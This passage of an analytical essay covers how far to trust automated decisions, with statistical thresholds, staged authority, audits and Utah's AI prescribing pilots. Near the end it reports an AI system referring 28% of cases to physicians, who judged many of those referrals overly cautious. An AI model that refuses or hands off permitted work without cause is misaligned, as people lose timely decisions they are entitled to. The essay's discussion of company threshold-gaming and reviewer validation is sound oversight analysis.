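The insurer should therefore keep the clerk for types of claim where a mistake does more than £500 of harm on average, such as hospital bills abroad, and could let the program settle claims for lost umbrellas without the clerk. The estimate of harm has to include harm to the customer. The government recorded Robodebt's false debts as savings, so a calculation based only on its accounts would never have justified a review.

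The 1% is an estimate. If it comes from a test of 300 claims with three errors, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 2.6%. At that rate, a clerk who still removes 60% of the errors prevents about 1.6 errors per 100 claims, and the break-even loss falls to about £190. When a mistake costs £300, the insurer would therefore drop the clerk if it used the 1% estimate but keep the clerk if it used the 2.6% limit.

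The upper limit is the better choice for deciding on authority, although a strict calculation of expected cost would use an average of the plausible rates, somewhere between 1% and 2.6%. Wrongly dropping a clerk is harder to notice and correct than wrongly keeping one. An insurer that drops a necessary clerk also loses the checks that would have revealed the mistake, whereas keeping an unnecessary one wastes £3 a claim and can be stopped next month. The estimate is especially misleading after a short test with no failures, because an estimated error rate of zero makes every review look worthless.

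### Where expected loss is a poor guide

Suppose a hospital's dosing program could make a fatal error, and the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million. If the program makes such an error once in ten million doses, the expected loss is 20p a dose, so a £3 review costs more than it saves. But after 30,000 doses without a fatal error, the hospital can rule out only error rates above about one in 10,000. At that rate the expected loss is £200 a dose, and review would be worth its cost even if it caught only one error in fifty. Whether review is worth its cost therefore depends almost entirely on the error rate, which nobody has measured. The money saved by skipping review also can't compensate a patient who dies.

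The city that refused housing benefit after the kitchen fire would owe the claimant a hearing even if it found that hearings cost more than the errors they correct, because the claimant has a right to one.

One remedy is to set a minimum level of caution that good scores elsewhere cannot reduce. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, do this in a framework for deciding how much evidence an AI agent needs in drug development. They score risk as

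$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}}$$

Here *A* runs from 1, for software that only looks things up, to 10, for software that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency run from 1 to 1.5, and the multiplier for effects on patients goes up to 3. An agent that carries out preapproved actions has an *A* of 7. If its actions are transparent and easy to reverse but directly affect patient care, it scores 7 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 21, which counts as "very high". A separate rule raises it to "critical", the top category, because it acts on patients by itself.

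Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative and leave it to later work to test whether different assessors would reach the same scores. The minimum is also crude, since it puts an acne cream in the same category as chemotherapy. The scale is more useful for deterministic software, because it gives a lower score for determinism only when somebody else acts on the result. A program that scores cases by fixed rules has an *A* of only 4, but one that also carries out the result belongs at 7.

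### Five stages of authority

A firm can extend a system's authority step by step, so that each stage provides evidence for the next.

| Stage | Evidence it yields | What should send the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Running silently: people decide, and the system records what it would have done | Error rates for both, if someone settles the disagreements | There is no earlier stage, so the firm repairs the system or drops it |
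| Proposing: a person sees the system's answer, then decides and acts | Whether the proposals improve people's decisions | People make more errors with the proposals than without them |
| Acting after approval: the system carries out an action once a person agrees | Whether it handles real tools and amounts correctly, and what reviewers catch | It attempts a forbidden action, or reviewers miss too many errors |
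| Acting with sampled audits: people check some decisions afterwards | The error rate when nobody steps in first | One serious error, or more minor ones than a number set beforehand |
| Acting within limits: fixed checks restrict it, and nobody reviews routine cases | Alarms, complaints and successful appeals | A failed limit, a new version, or an unfamiliar kind of case |

Silent running is the only stage at which people judge cases without the system's influence. Suppose the insurer's clerks and its silent program disagree on 90 of 1,000 claims, and a senior clerk finds that the program was right on 60 of them and the clerks on 30. The clerks were wrong on at least 6% of all the claims and the program on at least 3%. The clerks and the program may have made the same mistake on some of the other 910, so the senior clerk should check a sample of those too. Silent running can't show how customers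 will respond, because the program's decisions don't affect them yet.

Once clerks can see the program's answers, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the program is right. If agreement rises from 91% during silent running to 97%, the program has probably changed the clerks' minds on about six claims in a hundred. The insurer should find out whether those changes were improvements before it treats the 97% as a success.

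Sampled audits take little work but are slow to find errors. If auditors read a random tenth of decisions, they find on average one in ten of the errors. With an error rate of 1%, the program will make about 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, for each error the auditors find. That may be tolerable for lost umbrella claims, since the insurer can correct them later.

The last stage depends on what the system can do if a limit fails. Burugupalli and colleagues would judge an agent by every action it could plausibly take through its tools, passwords and connections, not only by the actions in its intended job. By that standard, a refund agent with full access to the shop's bank account should be judged as an agent that can empty the account.

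Rabanser and colleagues point out that the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes their failures serious. A firm should therefore require more reliability at each stage. If the insurer will accept wrong decisions on 0.4% of claims, the program can be wrong on 1% while a clerk catches 60% of its errors, but on no more than 0.4% once it acts alone. Showing that the program meets the 1% limit takes about 300 test claims without an error, and showing that it meets the 0.4% limit takes about 750. A firm should also judge safety separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do, so an agent that begins to break more rules should lose authority even if its overall success rate has risen.

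### Taking authority back

A firm should decide beforehand how many errors will make it require human approval again, because people who have championed a system can usually find a reason to excuse its latest error. Suppose the insurer accepts an error rate of 1% and audits 100 random decisions a month, so it expects to find one error. If the system meets that standard, the audit will find four or more errors in fewer than 2% of months, so four is a reasonable threshold for restoring human approval. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the first month's audit has about a 74% chance of reaching that threshold.

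A count like this works for ordinary mistakes. But a single payment that should have been impossible is enough reason to reduce the program's authority, because it shows that a limit has failed.

The insurer also needs people who can take over from the program. When Britain's flight-plan software stopped in 2023, staff entering plans by hand could handle only a small fraction of the usual number. An insurer that has dismissed its clerks can still formally return the program to the previous stage, but it will have nobody to approve the claims.

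### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from preapproved skin treatments. It can't prescribe pills and doesn't cover severe acne.

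The pilot starts at the approval stage, where two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Accounts differ on how often these reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes a post in which the company promises reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third, plus a review of every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician.

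To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If none of 100 patients had a serious event, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about 3%. With 500 patients, it would rule out rates above about 0.6%. If 10,000 people then used the app, there could still be up to about 300 serious events at the first rate, or 60 at the second.

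Even these figures make the system look safer than the evidence supports. In the first stage, two physicians can stop a bad prescription before it does harm, so a clean record shows only that the system and the physicians are safe together. Only the results from later patients show what happens when the system acts first. If there are 400 of those patients, the limit is 0.75%.

The agreement target is also easier to meet than it sounds. A system that physicians would disagree with on one prescription in ten would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100.

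Whether this is enough evidence depends on the possible harm. Most mistakes with an acne cream probably lead to irritated skin or spots that don't clear up, and the patient can stop using the cream. For harm of that kind, 500 patients and a prompt review afterwards seem adequate. But they provide very little evidence about rare but serious errors, such as mistaking a skin cancer for acne. The company could test for those errors with several hundred photographs of conditions that resemble acne, instead of waiting for a patient who has one.

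The same numbers would be inadequate for stronger drugs. In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The drugs it can renew include the blood thinner apixaban, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot could originally leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. That averaged little more than one prescription for each of the 191 drugs on the list, so a good overall result could have given the state almost no information about apixaban. The office has since required 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group advances. It has also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

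Utah's general policy follows much of the reasoning above. The office requires more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo, and a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. The office can also end an agreement at any time. Nolla remains liable for mistakes, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim responsibility for medical harm in its terms of service. But the targets in Nolla's announcement are for advancing to the next stage. A published error limit that automatically restored prior human approval would protect patients better than a general power to cancel, which officials may be slow to use.

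### Testing the reviewers

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill. This argument holds only if the physicians would notice a bad refill.

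Burugupalli and colleagues would require evidence of this. They assess an agent's risk before counting any human review, then treat the review as a control that needs validating like any other. They consider a review effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. Timing also matters. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may be unable to tell that the agent missed a record several steps earlier, and one who approves a plan at the start has little control over what the agent does later.

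Reviewers' high agreement with a system is poor evidence that they are paying attention. If the two physicians in Utah approved all of the first 100 prescriptions, the system might be excellent, or the physicians might be approving prescriptions without checking them. Planted errors, like those suggested for the refund shop's reviewers, can distinguish the two. If a physician who doesn't know which cases are planted catches all 30 errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of errors the physician misses.

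The result should also be used in the cost rule. The insurer's break-even loss of £500 was based on a clerk who removes 60% of errors. If a test shows that the clerk removes only 20%, review cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.8%, and the break-even loss rises to £1,500. Before giving the program more authority on claims between £500 and £1,500, the insurer has to ask whether it could improve the review, for example by giving the clerk more time or fewer claims.

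### When a company can move the numbers

Any threshold gives a company a reason to reach it by the easiest route. Even if nobody is trying to cheat, whether a company meets the threshold can depend on how it counts, as Doctronic's early results show. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended in its first five months. When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Only the second figure would meet a 95% target like Nolla's.

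The second figure is less informative because the second physician saw only cases the first had objected to, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer method would also send the second physician some cases the first had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, but they questioned 9% of the recommendations, so they were at least not approving everything. The state has begun an independent review.

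A company can also raise its agreement rate by handing difficult cases to people. Suppose physicians agree with a system on 99% of 80 easy cases and 75% of 20 hard ones. The overall rate is 94.2%, just short of the target. If the company hands half of the hard cases to people, the rate on the remaining 90 cases rises to 96.3%, although the system hasn't improved. This is a good way to protect patients, but the evidence covers only the mix of cases the system still handles.

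Doctronic's system referred 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. One of the company's founders said it could tune the system to approve more. Utah's officials were in no hurry for that change, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes them as saying that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome". If the company makes the change, it should have to show again how often physicians agree with the system, this time on the harder cases it would no longer refer to them.

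The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tries to limit gaming by approving the benchmarks itself, checking the key figures, and writing agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. These measures should help with any one pilot, but they do less to prevent expansion from one use to the next. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy there, warns that one approval can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone planned. A good record with acne cream is a reason to consider a second treatment, but that treatment needs its own evidence.

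### The cost of waiting

Delaying also does harm if the system is better than the people it would replace. Suppose the insurer's clerks, working without the program, get 2% of 10,000 monthly claims wrong, and the program would get 1% wrong. Each month of delay then causes 100 extra errors, which cost £50,000 in total at £500 each.

This objection matters more when evidence accumulates slowly. At 10,000 claims a month, the insurer can run the program silently on 3,000 claims in about nine days, so it loses little by waiting. A hospital that sees 50 patients a month with a certain disease would need five years to test as many cases. If the program is better than the hospital's doctors, patients would receive worse care in the meantime. The hospital could reasonably accept weaker evidence if it starts with decisions it can reverse and compares the program with its own doctors instead of demanding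 perfection.

In medicine, the alternative to a machine's decision may be a long wait for any decision. New patients in major American cities can wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment with a physician, according to national survey data cited by Doctronic (Medical Economics, 2026). Someone with acne may go without treatment. But the app can shorten that wait while physicians still approve every prescription, because reading a completed questionnaire and photographs takes much less time than an appointment. As long as there are enough physicians to keep up, the wait is a strong argument for letting the app prepare prescriptions, but a weaker one for letting it issue them alone.
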